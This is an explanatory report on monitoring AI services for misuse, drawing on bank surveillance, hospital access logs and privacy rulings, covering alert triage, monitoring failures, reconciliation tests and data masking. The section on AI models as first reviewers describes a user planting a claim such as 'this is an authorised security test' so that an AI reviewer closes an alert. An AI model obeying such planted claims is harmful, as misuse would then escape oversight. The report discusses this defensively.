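Random checks deter people only if they have something to lose. A hospital employee risks a job, but an anonymous customer may risk only an account that costs a few pounds to replace. Suppose the customer gains 400 points from undetected misuse and loses 20 if a reviewer closes the account. The provider would then have to check more than 95% of alerts about such customers before they could expect to lose by misusing the system. Audit games are therefore a better guide to checking an AI provider's own staff and verified customers than to checking the general public.

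### Adding a warning on the screen

An on-screen warning can help deter misuse without adding reviews. In the 2019 model, an employee whose access triggers an alert may see a warning that the access could be investigated, and can then turn back or open the record. Reviewers check a selection of the day's alerts afterwards.

The auditor can review about 21 of the 197 surname alerts. Without warnings, a violator has an 89% chance of escaping review and expects to gain by going ahead. If the system shows a warning on 129 of the alerts, chosen at random, and the auditor spends all 21 reviews on those, one in six warned accesses gets a review. That is just enough to reduce the violator's expected payoff to zero. If violators who see the warning then turn back, as the model assumes, a violator gets through only on one of the 68 alerts without a warning, a chance of about 35%.

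Warnings also stop people who have a good reason to open the record. Vanderbilt already had warnings on some records, and users turned back 18.6% of the time. The researchers treated all of these users as legitimate. At that rate, the 129 daily warnings in the example would turn back about 24 people. Some of them may need the record to treat a patient and others may be snooping, but the log doesn't show which.

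The researchers tried penalties of 1 to 10 points for each legitimate user who turned back. They also set aside 1% or 5% of the reviews for people who tried again after a warning. The table gives the gain in the auditor's score compared with the same game without warnings.

| Reviews a day | Gain with a 1-point penalty and 1% of reviews kept back | Gain with a 10-point penalty and 5% kept back |
|---|---|---|
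| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

The first column of gains shows the most favourable case. The auditor loses between 400 and 2,000 points for a missed violation, so even with the 10-point penalty, turning back a doctor counts as a minor inconvenience. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no perfect way to measure the harm from turning a doctor back.

The gains are also improvements in a score rather than measured reductions in snooping. The volumes came from a real hospital, but the researchers observed no attackers and instead assumed a single, perfectly rational violator who knew the auditor's policy. An employee curious about a neighbour is unlikely to work out the odds, and might turn back at any warning or ignore them all. The model is a good reason to try warnings, but measuring how much misuse they prevent would require a trial with real employees.

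In the example, an access that triggers no warning is not reviewed. An employee who notices this could keep turning back at warnings until a record opens without one. To counter this, the researchers suggest watching for repeated attempts, and they held back some reviews for that purpose. A hospital can do this only if its log records the warning and the decision to turn back, even when nobody opens the file.

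### Tuning thresholds and ranking alerts

The usual response to too many alerts is to tighten the thresholds. ASIC reported that adjusting its alert settings to eliminate false positives had reduced the number of alerts by more than 3,000. That was a cut of about 13%, leaving 20,029 alerts, of which 131 needed further consideration. The drop doesn't show whether any of the removed alerts would have led to a real case, and ASIC also noted that alert numbers depend on trading conditions.

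An organisation can find out more by running the old and new settings on the same stored events and reviewing a sample of the alerts that only the old settings raise. In the opening example, a stricter threshold might reduce the false positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 80%. Reviewers would then have about 1,080 alerts instead of 10,098, but the provider would miss 20 misusers instead of one. That may be acceptable for spam but not for help with a biological weapon.

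1LoD's *Surveillance time to be bold* describes the alternative of keeping thresholds loose and ranking alerts by risk, so that people review the highest-ranked alerts and software handles the rest. Suppose the provider in the opening example has time for 500 reviews. Reviewers who pick alerts at random will find about five misusers, but they will find about 50 if they review the top 500 and the ranking has put half of the 99 flagged misusers there.

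Ranking alerts can hide as much misuse as a strict threshold, because reviewers may never read the low-ranked ones. The ranking should reflect how much harm the misuse could do as well as how likely it is. Otherwise, a probable case of spam will rank above a possible case of weapons research. Offenders can also learn how to stay low in the queue. Reserving, say, 50 of the 500 reviews for a random sample of lower-ranked alerts raises their risk of being caught there, and shows the provider which kinds of misuse its ranking undervalues.

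### Grouping alerts by account

Reviewing all the alerts about one person together saves time and gives the reviewer more evidence. If a detector flagged 10,000 individual requests from 2,500 accounts, grouping the alerts by account would leave reviewers with 2,500 cases to open. In Vanderbilt's data, the researchers used a simple form of grouping and combined alerts when one access broke several rules. An employee who opened the record of a patient with the same surname and address therefore triggered only one alert.

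Grouping can also connect alerts from different months. AFME gives the example of a client who makes one profitable trade just before a price jumps. That trade alone may not justify a STOR, but one might be justified if the client makes similar trades or is found weeks later to have a link to the company. By then, the first reviewer may have forgotten the case or left. Some people in the industry want systems that record cases like this and automatically show them beside any new alert about the same client.

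Some banks hope to go further and score each trader or client instead of each alert. AFME presents this as a goal, not a proven method. Brown and colleagues provide some evidence for the approach in AI, since their best detector did better when it judged users than when it judged single requests.

If the system scores an account by averaging its requests, one request for help with a poison can barely change the score of an account with a thousand requests about cooking. Using the score of the most suspicious request avoids this, but a developer's account with a million requests will nearly always contain something alarming. A provider can compare large accounts with one another, and judge a developer's end users separately where the log identifies them. A history of near misses also needs to expire. Otherwise, a customer who triggered three false alarms will look more suspicious at the fourth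 merely because the detector keeps making the same mistake.

### Sampling use that raised no alert

All these methods start from alerts, so none can find misuse that the detector missed. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged use can find it, but only if the misuse is fairly common. If 1% of unflagged accounts were running a new kind of scam, a sample of 1,000 accounts would contain about ten of them.

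Rare misuse is much harder to find this way. Suppose the detector in the opening example catches only half the misusers, leaving 50 among about 990,000 unflagged accounts. A sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of including even one. If reviewers find none, the provider can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3,000 unflagged accounts involve misuse. A clean sample is therefore very weak evidence that the detector works, especially since reviewers may fail to recognise a harmful project.

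The provider will usually find more misuse by sampling where it is more likely, such as among accounts that scored just below the threshold. AFME reports that some banks investigate a particular risk without waiting for an alert, for example by examining all trading around a market shock or all trading by a group of high-risk customers. An AI provider could search its logs in the same way after learning of a new scam. Such searches depend on somebody knowing what to look for, so a small random sample is still worth keeping to find misuse that nobody expected. Reviewers of any sample will also read the conversations of people whom nobody suspects, which is a reason to keep samples small.

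### AI models as first reviewers

An AI model can read all 10,098 alerts in the opening example, close those that look innocent and pass the rest to people. According to 1LoD, some banks, mostly mid-sized ones, have bought services in which AI agents replace the analysts who look at alerts first. The agents collect the relevant records, explain what happened and make a first assessment. Banks have started mainly with emails, chats and calls, because the agents handle language better than trading data.

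People in the industry disagree about how much of alert review to hand over. A head of trade surveillance at a large US investment bank said the bank would never let an outside service sort its alerts, because it would lose control of a core process. Richard Littlechild of the FCA writes in the report's foreword that the regulator welcomes new technology but considers human judgement vital. 1LoD suggests that having people oversee the AI may only move the bottleneck to a later step. This objection is fair if people have to repeat all the AI's work, but not if they check a well-chosen part of it.

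Banks' use of these agents doesn't show that they are accurate, and an agent that works well on traders' chats may do badly on requests to an AI model. A provider can estimate the effect of using an agent from its own cases. If the AI reviewer performs like the second stage in the opening example, it passes on 589 alerts and closes 9,509. Human reviewers then have about 94% fewer alerts to check, but about ten of the closed alerts are real misuse.

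Rechecking a sample of the closed alerts will often miss all ten. AFME found that banks re-examine about 5% of their alert reviews on average, with some checking as few as 1% and others 10% or more. A 5% sample would take 475 further reviews and have about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten. The banks with the most developed processes take larger samples where the risk is greater. An AI provider could likewise recheck a larger share of the closed alerts that had high scores or involved the most serious kinds of harm.

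The AI reviewer may also share the detector's blind spots, especially if the provider built both from the same model. Unlike a human reviewer, it can also confuse its instructions with the material it is judging. A user might write "this is an authorised security test" in the hope that the AI reviewer will accept the claim and close the alert. The provider should tell the AI reviewer to treat such claims as unproven, and give it records that the user can't edit, such as the account's verified employer and approved work. For the most serious misuse, the AI reviewer can still gather evidence and suggest which alerts to review first, but a person should decide whether to close them.

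## Testing whether the monitoring works and covers everything

When monitoring software breaks, the alerts stop, and people can easily mistake the lack of alerts for good behaviour. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) reports that some financial firms took two years or more to notice that their market abuse alerts had failed. The faults occurred in both purchased and in-house software.

### Alerts that failed for years

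One firm bought a system that raised an insider-dealing alert only if a news story and a large price move accompanied the trade. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the system raised no insider-dealing alerts for more than three years. The firm found out when the FCA asked about a suspicious trade that the firm had not reported.

A partial failure is harder to notice. Another firm wrote its own alert for corporate bonds, meant to flag a trade if the price moved sharply within a set period afterwards. Because of a coding mistake, the alert also required the firm to have traded the bond on the day the price moved. This made no difference for bonds the firm traded every day. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond on Monday and its price jumped on Wednesday, no alert appeared unless the firm traded it again that day. Alerts about busier bonds kept arriving, and some led to STORs, so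 the firm assumed the software worked. It discovered the mistake several years later, when trading staff reported a suspicion and the compliance team found no matching alert.

The FCA also describes a firm that let some clients send orders straight to an exchange. For several years, its surveillance system did not receive those orders, but alerts about its other business gave the firm the same false reassurance.

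A single test trade could have exposed each fault if it had followed the same path as real orders and, for the bond alert, involved a rarely traded bond.

### What nine investment banks tested

In 2023 the FCA reviewed how nine investment banks tested their alerts for front running, which means trading ahead of a client's order to profit from the price move it will cause. Most of the banks had a formal testing procedure, and most ran some kind of test every year. The tests fell into four types:

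| Test | Question | Which of the three faults it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Are the thresholds set sensibly? | None |
| Logic | Does the rule describe the abuse correctly? | None, if the tester looked only at the intended rule |
| Code | Does the software follow the rule? | The bond alert |
| Data | Does everything arrive, and is it accurate? | The news feed and the missing orders |

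About half the banks concentrated on calibration, and banks that tested it separately generally tested it more often than the others did. That was probably the wrong priority, because changing a threshold can't help catch an order that never reaches the monitoring system. The FCA cautions that it looked at only nine firms and one type of alert. But an AI provider could easily make the same mistake by spending months adjusting a classifier's threshold without checking which requests reach the classifier.

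### JPMorgan and the data that nobody checked

In 2024, three US regulators penalised JPMorgan, the biggest US bank, for much larger gaps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, set out the facts in *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024). From 2014 to 2021, the bank's surveillance software never received billions of order messages from one US exchange, more than 99% of the bank's order messages there. The bank said most came from three algorithmic trading firms with sponsored access, which lets clients send orders directly to an exchange under a bank's membership. Gaps of varying size affected at least 30 trading venues worldwide.

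The bank had failed to set up some of its data feeds properly. Its quarterly check that order and trade data had arrived in full might have revealed this, but the check left out data that came directly from exchanges. The bank had assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" and needed no testing. An exchange's records may well be accurate, but the bank still had to check that it was receiving all of them.

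JPMorgan discovered the gaps in June 2021 while connecting a new exchange, and reported them to the CFTC that year. Nine months before the discovery, when it settled spoofing charges, the bank had told the CFTC that its improved systems monitored more than 40 futures and options exchanges. A list of monitored exchanges could have included the worst-affected one, because a few of the bank's messages there were reaching the surveillance software. The bank needed to know what share of its orders on each exchange reached the software.

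The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a $250 million penalty on JPMorgan in its *Consent Order*. The Federal Reserve added $98.2 million and the CFTC $200 million, but the CFTC credited $100 million of the other payments against its own penalty, so the total was about $448 million (Johnson, 2024, *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*). JPMorgan admitted the size and causes of the gaps to the CFTC, but neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings. The CFTC order does not state how much abuse went unnoticed, but it required the bank to look back for any it had missed. In March 2026 the OCC ended an order over the bank's surveillance after deciding it was no longer necessary, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade* (2026).

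Other penalties have been far smaller. A-Team Insight's *FCA Fines Citigroup Global Markets £12.5 Million for Market Abuse Failings* describes a UK fine for surveillance that could not properly detect certain types of abuse. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, fined a large bank $512,000 for leaving several kinds of securities out of its automated surveillance from 2009 to 2023. The surveillance vendor SteelEye, which doesn't name the bank, reports in *FINRA Fines Tier-One Bank for Trade Surveillance Failures* that about 5,000 alerts never appeared as a result. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that the FCA has again found failures that left banks with monitoring gaps they had not noticed.

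### A broker whose alerts fell as its trading grew

A much smaller case shows how simple the warning signs can be. In June 2024 Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a London broker, launched a platform where clients could place their own orders for contracts for difference, which are bets on a share's price. Trades on the platform did not reach the surveillance system, and nobody had the job of checking that they did. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2026) records that trades rose by 45% over the next four months while alerts fell by 42%. Alerts per trade therefore fell by about 60%.

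The board didn't see this because its monthly report gave only that month's alerts, without earlier months for comparison or a breakdown by type. Some types of alert had never appeared, and nobody checked whether they worked. The firm also missed a hint in August, when the FCA queried trade reports that all had a time of 00:00:00. Staff traced the error to the new platform and fixed it, but did not find the missing surveillance data.

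The firm found the gap in late September, after the FCA asked why it had not reported two clients. The clients had bought into a company a week before news of a takeover and made almost £1.6 million between them. When the firm later ran the 2,194 missed trades through a new surveillance system, it got 2,916 alerts and sent the FCA several late STORs. The FCA fined it £338,000.

The firm could rerun the trades because it still had them. If an AI provider deletes conversations after 30 days and takes four months to find a gap in its monitoring, it can recheck only those from the last 30 days.

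Once a fault is found, somebody also has to fix it or compensate for it. The broker's board had known since December 2023 that the surveillance system was failing to pick up news stories for its insider-dealing alerts. The supplier did not fix the fault, and the replacement system went live only in April 2025.

### NHS analysts outside the access log

Hospital staff usually open a patient's file through a record system that logs their access, but data analysts can get the same information by querying the databases behind it. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *Child rapist could have profiled victims through unaudited access to NHS databases* reported a whistleblower's claim that many NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England, don't log these queries in a way that shows who looked up whom. A typical hospital has up to 20 such analysts, who can see most patients' personal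 details.

The article followed the conviction of a former analyst at a hospital trust in Coventry for sexual offences against children. Police said he targeted his victims through Snapchat, and the trust found no sign that he had used his job to commit the crimes. A check of his access to patient records also raised no concerns, but it could not have covered his database queries if they weren't logged.

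The claim about "many" trusts comes from one anonymous source. NHS England replied that all trusts must keep audit logs of access to information, but a requirement doesn't show that every trust complies. A mental health trust in Birmingham answered "No" when Computer Weekly asked whether it audited analysts' access to patient data (BSMHFT, *FOI 036/2026 Response*, 2026). That confirms the gap at one trust, but it may not extend to national systems. According to a minister's written answer to Parliament, one national data system logs all access (Gill, *NHS*, 2026).

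Health organisations sent the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, more than 300 reports of unauthorised access in roughly the first ten months of 2026. An organisation that sent none may have had no unauthorised access, or may have failed to detect it. In November the regulator asked over 200 health leaders for their personal assurance that their safeguards work in practice, according to the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). The National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026) says that many cases are discovered only when a patient or colleague raises a concern, so nobody knows the true scale of the problem.

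### A test procedure for an AI provider

The bank, the broker and the NHS trust all had monitoring that worked on some routes and missed others. An AI provider can start its tests by listing every route to its models.

| Route | What the provider might overlook |
|---|---|
| Its own app | Free users, and new features such as voice that send requests by a different path |
| API | Old versions that some customers still use, and large batches of requests that run overnight |
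| Cloud companies that sell access | Whether the provider or the cloud company checks for misuse, and who can see the log |
| Internal tools | Requests from staff and test systems, which nobody bills |
| Customers exempt from retention | Whether any check runs before the conversation disappears |

The safer way to list the routes to the models is to check the computers that run them and identify every program that has sent them a request in the past month, since a list written from memory will omit forgotten routes. Each route needs a named person responsible for its monitoring. Before a new route opens to customers, that person should send a test request through it and confirm that the request appears in the log with a classifier score.

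#### Reconciling the counts

Reconciliation means comparing two independent counts of the same thing. Bills are a good source for one count, because customers complain if a provider charges them for requests they didn't make. Bills don't cover free or internal use, so the provider also needs a count from the computers that run the models. Both counts must be independent of the log. If the billing system takes its numbers from the log, a request missing from the log will also be missing from the bills.

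The figures below are invented and cover one day.

| Route | Source of the count | Requests made | Requests logged | Requests scored for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Model computers | 6,000,000 | 5,999,400 | 5,999,400 |
| API | Bills | 3,000,000 | 2,999,700 | 2,999,700 |
| Cloud company A | Bills | 700,000 | 699,930 | 350,000 |
| Cloud company B | Bills | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal tools | Model computers | 100,000 | 93,000 | 93,000 |
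| **Total** | | **10,000,000** | **9,792,030** | **9,442,100** |

The log contains 98% of all requests but none from cloud company B, probably because nobody connected that feed. It is missing 7% of requests from the internal tools, perhaps because one tool bypasses the log. It is also missing about one in 10,000 requests from each of the app, the API and cloud company A. Requests in progress at midnight could explain these smaller gaps, but the provider should check that the missing requests don't all belong to a few accounts.

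Nearly all of cloud company A's requests are in the log, but only half have a fraud score, so the other half could not have triggered a fraud alert. A provider that compared only bills and log entries would miss the unscored requests.

The log's total can also match the bills when the log is wrong, for example if it lost 40,000 requests and recorded another 40,000 twice. Comparing the records by each request's ID number would catch both errors. For customers exempt from retention, the provider can make the same comparison if it is allowed to keep the ID number and a note that the check ran, but not the conversation.

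#### Planting test cases

Reconciliation shows that requests reach the classifier, but not that misuse triggers an alert. Staff can test this by planting misuse, for example by asking the model to write scam messages to an invented person. They should do this through every route and for every type of alert, using accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. Monitoring software often treats staff accounts differently, so a test from a staff account may prove little.

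The bond alert shows why testing each alert with one obvious case is not enough. Staff should also vary one detail at a time, such as the language, the length of the conversation or the number of accounts involved. For example, the software might catch a scam request in English but miss the same request in Portuguese, a gap that tests in English alone would not reveal.

Some planted test cases should reach human reviewers, who shouldn't know which alerts are tests. The provider can then see whether reviewers recognise the misuse and how long they take to decide. Someone outside the review team needs to keep a list of the planted cases so that they don't end up in the misuse statistics or the classifier's training data.

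A daily automatic test of each route would catch a broken feed quickly. The full set of cases can run less often, and after any change to the log, the classifiers or the products that feed them. The provider should be able to run these tests without a supplier's tools. *Month-long power glitch hits key APAC trade surveillance tool* (Clancy, 2026) reports that after Nasdaq restored the alerts in its surveillance product, users said its testing and calibration functions were still disrupted.

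#### Watching for drops in alerts

Between tests, the provider can track alerts per million requests by route and alert type. A fall of 60%, like the London broker's, would be obvious on a chart. The total alone could hide a failure, because a surge of spam alerts can offset fraud alerts that have stopped.

The less often an alert normally appears, the longer it can be absent before there is reason to worry. If one type appears at random twice a week on average, about one week in seven will have none by chance. Three weeks without any would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. Alerts can also drop because misuse has fallen, for example after the provider bans a large group of scammers. Planting a test case helps distinguish this from a software fault, since the alert should still appear if the software is working.

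### Estimating the misuse that was missed

Planted cases test only the kinds of misuse that staff thought of. To estimate how much real misuse the monitoring misses, the provider can review a random sample of accounts that raised no alert:

missed misusers ≈ unflagged accounts × misusers found in the sample ÷ accounts in the sample

Suppose a provider has caught 3,000 misusers in a month and has 2,000,000 unflagged accounts. Reviewers check 2,000 unflagged accounts at random and find six misusers. The estimated number of missed misusers is 2,000,000 × 6 ÷ 2,000, or 6,000. Estimated recall, the share of all misusers that the provider caught, is then 3,000 out of 9,000, or about 33%.

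The sample contained only six missed misusers, and another sample might have contained three or ten. The 95% range for the total is about 2,200 to 13,000, which puts recall between 19% and 58%. Even at the top of that range, the monitoring misses about 42% of misusers.

The method fails when misuse is very rare, because the sample will usually contain none of it. Suppose that only 60 of the unflagged accounts are seeking help with weapons. If a sample of 2,000 happens to include one, the formula gives an estimate of 1,000, which is far too high. To expect to find six of the 60, reviewers would have to check 200,000 accounts. At ten minutes each, that would take 19 people a full year.

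Reviewers' mistakes also distort the result. If they wrongly judge one innocent account in 1,000 to be misuse, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two such errors. Scaled up to 2 million accounts, those errors will add about 2,000 nonexistent misusers to the provider's estimate of how many it missed. A second reviewer should check every misuse finding in the sample.

A provider that samples more heavily among high-scoring accounts has to weight the results. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged accounts and 1,000 of the other 1,980,000. Each misuser in the high-scoring sample represents 20 accounts, so finding 15 implies about 300 missed misusers in that group. But even if reviewers find none in the other sample, the larger group could still contain almost 6,000.

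Reports from outside provide another estimate of recall. Whenever a victim, the police or another company reports an account, the provider can check whether its own software had already flagged it. The London broker had no such check for suspicions raised by its trading staff, and the FCA thought a check would probably have exposed the fault sooner. If outsiders report 40 scam accounts in a year and the software had flagged 12 of them, recall for scams of that kind is roughly 30%. This figure leaves out scams that nobody noticed or reported. When people use the system for help with weapons, there may be no victim to complain until it is too late, so the provider has to rely mainly on planted cases.

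## Protecting the privacy of the people who are logged

Checking for misuse exposes many people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, reviewers who read every alert would open the conversations of 9,999 innocent customers to find 99 misusers. The same log would also be useful to a thief, a blackmailer or a curious employee.

The harm from a leak depends on what the log records. An order record shows that someone bought shares. A hospital's access log can show that a person received treatment, and the clinic's name may show what the treatment was for. An AI log may hold whole conversations, including things the user has told nobody else and details about relatives who never used the service. Removing detail makes the log safer to keep but removes evidence an investigator may need.

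### The dispute over names in CAT

The Consolidated Audit Trail grew out of the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell about 9% in under an hour, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Regulators wanted to reconstruct such events and quickly identify the customers involved, so the original plan included customers' personal details, in a separate database from their trades. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes how it removed them in stages:

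| Date | Personal details that brokers had to report |
|---|---|
| 2016 plan | Names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers |
| March 2020 | Names, addresses and birth years |
| February 2025 | The same, but optional for people with a US social security or taxpayer number |
| January 2026 | None, for any customer |

The critics' main argument was that the data could be stolen. A criminal who knows an investor's name, address and birth year can pose as the investor to a broker, or as the broker to the investor. Brokers also feared the cost of a breach in a system they didn't control. Representative Barry Loudermilk called the collection unconstitutional and "entirely unnecessary", according to his office's *Rep. Loudermilk Reintroduces Legislation Protecting Americans’ Personal Financial Privacy* (2025). FINRA told the SEC that it could oversee the market effectively without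 investors' personal details, which is useful evidence because FINRA's own investigators use CAT.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, defended the collection. It argued that without the data, regulators would take longer to identify manipulators, and that investors would gain little because criminals could still steal the same details from banks and brokers. The SEC replied that it could at least remove the risk that CAT itself created. The change would also save $7 million to $9 million a year.

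Investigators can no longer search CAT by name or address and have to ask a broker who a customer is, which the SEC admitted is a loss. Foreign investors who show different identity documents to different brokers may end up with several customer codes, and regulators no longer have the names that helped them connect those codes. SEC staff said that asking a broker can take materially longer, but that the delay generally doesn't impede an investigation. The order gives no measurements to support that claim, which is plausible for an insider-dealing case that lasts months but less so for a crash that lasts minutes.

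The January 2026 order also requires CAT's operator to either delete details that brokers had already reported or make them inaccessible to regulators. Deletion protects investors better, because a hacker could still steal data that is only hidden from regulators. An AI provider that promises to remove personal data should therefore delete it, not just hide it from its reviewers.

#### Whether a customer code protects anyone

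CAT still gives each customer a code, which is derived from the customer's social security number in two steps. First, the broker puts the number through a hash, a formula that always turns the same input into the same scrambled output and is hard to reverse. The broker sends only this output to an isolated part of CAT, so CAT never receives the social security number. The isolated part then turns the output into the final code, which the broker never learns.

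The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that a thief who stole the intermediate values could recover the social security numbers by hashing all billion possible numbers and looking for matches. At a million attempts per second, this would take about 17 minutes. CAT's operators said they have to keep the intermediate values, because otherwise they couldn't recognise a returning customer and would issue a new code each time. To protect the values, they keep them in a separate database that very few staff can access.

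An AI provider that hashes phone numbers has the same problem, because a computer can try every possible number. Mixing a secret key into the hash and storing the key elsewhere helps, since a thief then needs both the hashes and the key.

Even a code that nobody can reverse connects everything one person does. SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, told the SEC that once regulators learn who is behind a code, they can follow that person's trades indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association wants to abolish individual codes. But without them, regulators could no longer easily spot a spoofer who splits orders between brokers. An AI provider could instead change each user's code every year to limit how much history each code connects. Investigators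 would then need special approval to link a user's old and new codes.

#### Asking for a name only when there is a reason

Removing names from CAT moved some of the risk to an older system, Electronic Blue Sheets. Exchanges went back to using it to ask brokers for names, and its records contain unscrambled social security numbers. SIFMA (2026) proposes replacing Blue Sheets with a secure central system that regulators could use to identify the accounts behind trades they had flagged in CAT. The SEC has encouraged the industry to build a similar system.

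A bill in Congress, the *Protecting Investors Personally Identifiable Information Act*, would make the limits stricter. According to congress.wiki, the SEC could request personal details only for an investigation or related enforcement matter, and would have to destroy them within a day after the matter ends. This protects investors, but it could make it harder to check later whether the SEC had a good reason for the request. Keeping a record of the request, without the personal details, would largely solve this.

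In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would still submit substantially the same trade data, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### Patients who want to know who opened their records

People recorded in a log may also want to use it themselves. A patient can recognise misuse that the hospital's software can't if, for example, she knows that a nurse who opened her record is her ex-husband's new partner. In the United States, though, HIPAA only lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures of their data to others. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and running the hospital, and it doesn't show which hospital employees looked at the record.

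In May 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed giving patients the right to an "access report" naming everyone who had opened their electronic records. Hospitals objected that the reports would be expensive to produce and that few patients would ask for them. Many also worried about exposing their staff. The department never adopted the proposal, and announced in December 2018 that it intended to withdraw it.

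Estonia's national health portal lets patients see who has opened their records, and Denmark's has a similar service. Australia's My Health Record shows which organisation opened a record but generally not which employee. Patients can therefore notice that an unfamiliar clinic opened their record, but they usually can't tell whether it was a neighbour who works there.

A list of names can also be confusing. Fabbri and LeFevre give the example of a patient who knows her doctor but not the radiologist who read her X-ray. She might report a proper access, which the hospital would then have to investigate. An explanation beside the name, such as that the radiologist reviewed the X-rays for her doctor, would probably prevent many needless complaints.

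### The Pankki S ruling

In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered what people may learn from an access log. J.M. was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times late the previous year. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, he asked the bank who had looked, when and why.

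The bank explained the reason but refused to name the employees. J.M. had advised a customer whose debtor shared his surname. The bank's auditors had checked whether J.M. was the debtor, which might have created a conflict of interest, and concluded that there was none. J.M. doubted this explanation. The Finnish data protection authority rejected his complaint because it considered the log to be data about the employees, not about him.

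The court disagreed with the authority about most of the log, ruling that J.M. had a right to know the dates and purposes of the consultations. Without them, he couldn't check whether the bank had used his data lawfully. Knowing how often staff looked could also help him judge whether the stated purpose was true. The right covered these consultations even though they took place before the GDPR applied, because he made his request afterwards.

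He had no general right to the employees' names. The court said a person can get them only if they are essential to exercising his or her rights under the GDPR and the employees' own rights are taken into account. Someone who doubts the organisation's explanation can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information and check it.

The ruling depends on the employees having acted on the bank's instructions. A snooper acts without instructions, so the victim has a stronger argument for learning the snooper's name. But the victim may need the name to discover that the access was snooping. A hospital could reduce this problem by letting patients ask about particular people. If a patient asks whether her sister-in-law opened her file, the hospital can check and investigate without naming everyone else who opened it.

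The ruling also means organisations can't treat the log as purely internal. Denmark's regulator had regarded logs as a security measure outside the right of access, according to Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files*. The court added that the right doesn't depend on an organisation's line of business, so its reasoning should also apply when an AI provider's staff open a European user's conversation. The provider should therefore record the purpose each time they do. National laws can restrict the right in some circumstances. This matters because telling a suspected scammer about a review could ruin the investigation.

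### The interests of the staff in the log

An access log is also a detailed record of its users' working day. It can show when a nurse started work, how quickly she moved between patients and when she stopped. A manager could use it to compare staff productivity, even though the hospital said the log was for catching snooping. Staff who discover this may reasonably object, and may start sharing logins to avoid being monitored, which would make the log less useful.

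Disclosing names can also put staff at risk. A psychiatric nurse may have good reason to keep her full name from a violent patient, and an AI reviewer may not want a banned user to know who closed the account. Telling the patient or user only the employee's job title and the date and purpose of the access avoids most of this danger. The organisation still has to record the employee's name, which the hospital in *I v. Finland* failed to do.

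An employee who appears in an alert should have a chance to explain. In the Pankki S case, every employee who had looked at J.M.'s data gave the bank's auditors a statement explaining why. The organisation should also limit use of the log to a short list of purposes, such as investigating misuse and fixing faults, and require separate approval for anything else.

### Choices for AI conversations

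An AI provider can protect users' privacy by storing less data about them, showing its staff less of that data, or controlling what staff do with it. Each method hides some misuse as well as some innocent use.

#### Storing scores without the text

The provider can run its safety classifiers on each request, store the scores, and delete the conversation. Someone who stole the log would learn that account 3391 scored 0.91 for fraud, but not what its owner wrote.

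If a log keeps only a classifier's score and not the conversation, nobody can check whether the score was right. If most alerts are false, reviewers will need the text to tell innocent accounts from misusers. A customer who appealed against a ban would have no evidence to point to. The provider also couldn't recheck old conversations after discovering a new kind of scam or fixing a broken classifier. Scores can also be sensitive, since a high score for self-harm reveals something about a person's health.

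A sensible compromise is to keep the text of flagged conversations longer and delete the rest sooner. This works well for misuse that is visible in one conversation, but badly when someone divides a project into harmless-looking parts, because the early parts raise no alert and may be deleted before the last one does. Keeping a short tally of dangerous components, as Isak and Dressman's detector does, would preserve some of that evidence without the full text.

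#### Masking identities until a reviewer confirms the alert

Reviewers can usually judge a conversation without knowing whose it is. The provider can therefore reveal information in stages, much as regulators now do with CAT:

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | The type of alert and the passage that caused it, with names blanked out | The passage looks like misuse |
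| Review | The whole conversation, a customer code, and facts such as "shares a payment card with 40 accounts" | A second reviewer agrees that it is misuse and that somebody needs the name |
| Confirmed misuse | The customer's name and contact details | Nothing further to reveal |

Reviewers can handle many cases without learning who owns an account, because software can suspend it without showing them the owner's name. A provider might need the name to report a serious threat to the police. If someone's life may be in danger, a single reviewer should be able to reveal the name immediately, and a colleague should check the decision the next day.

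Masking protects users from reviewers who might recognise a friend or a celebrity, and from bias based on a name. It doesn't make the conversation anonymous, because people often write their own names and software that blanks them out will miss some. A user who mentions being the only vet in a small town is identifiable even without a name. Masking also slows investigations of linked accounts, because investigators may have to ask for details they could otherwise compare themselves.

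#### Summarising use in aggregate

Sometimes a provider wants to know how people use a model without looking at any particular person. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
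3. A model writes a title and description for each group, such as "help with job applications". The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another check by a model removes descriptions that might identify someone. The system then arranges the remaining groups under broader topics for analysts to browse.

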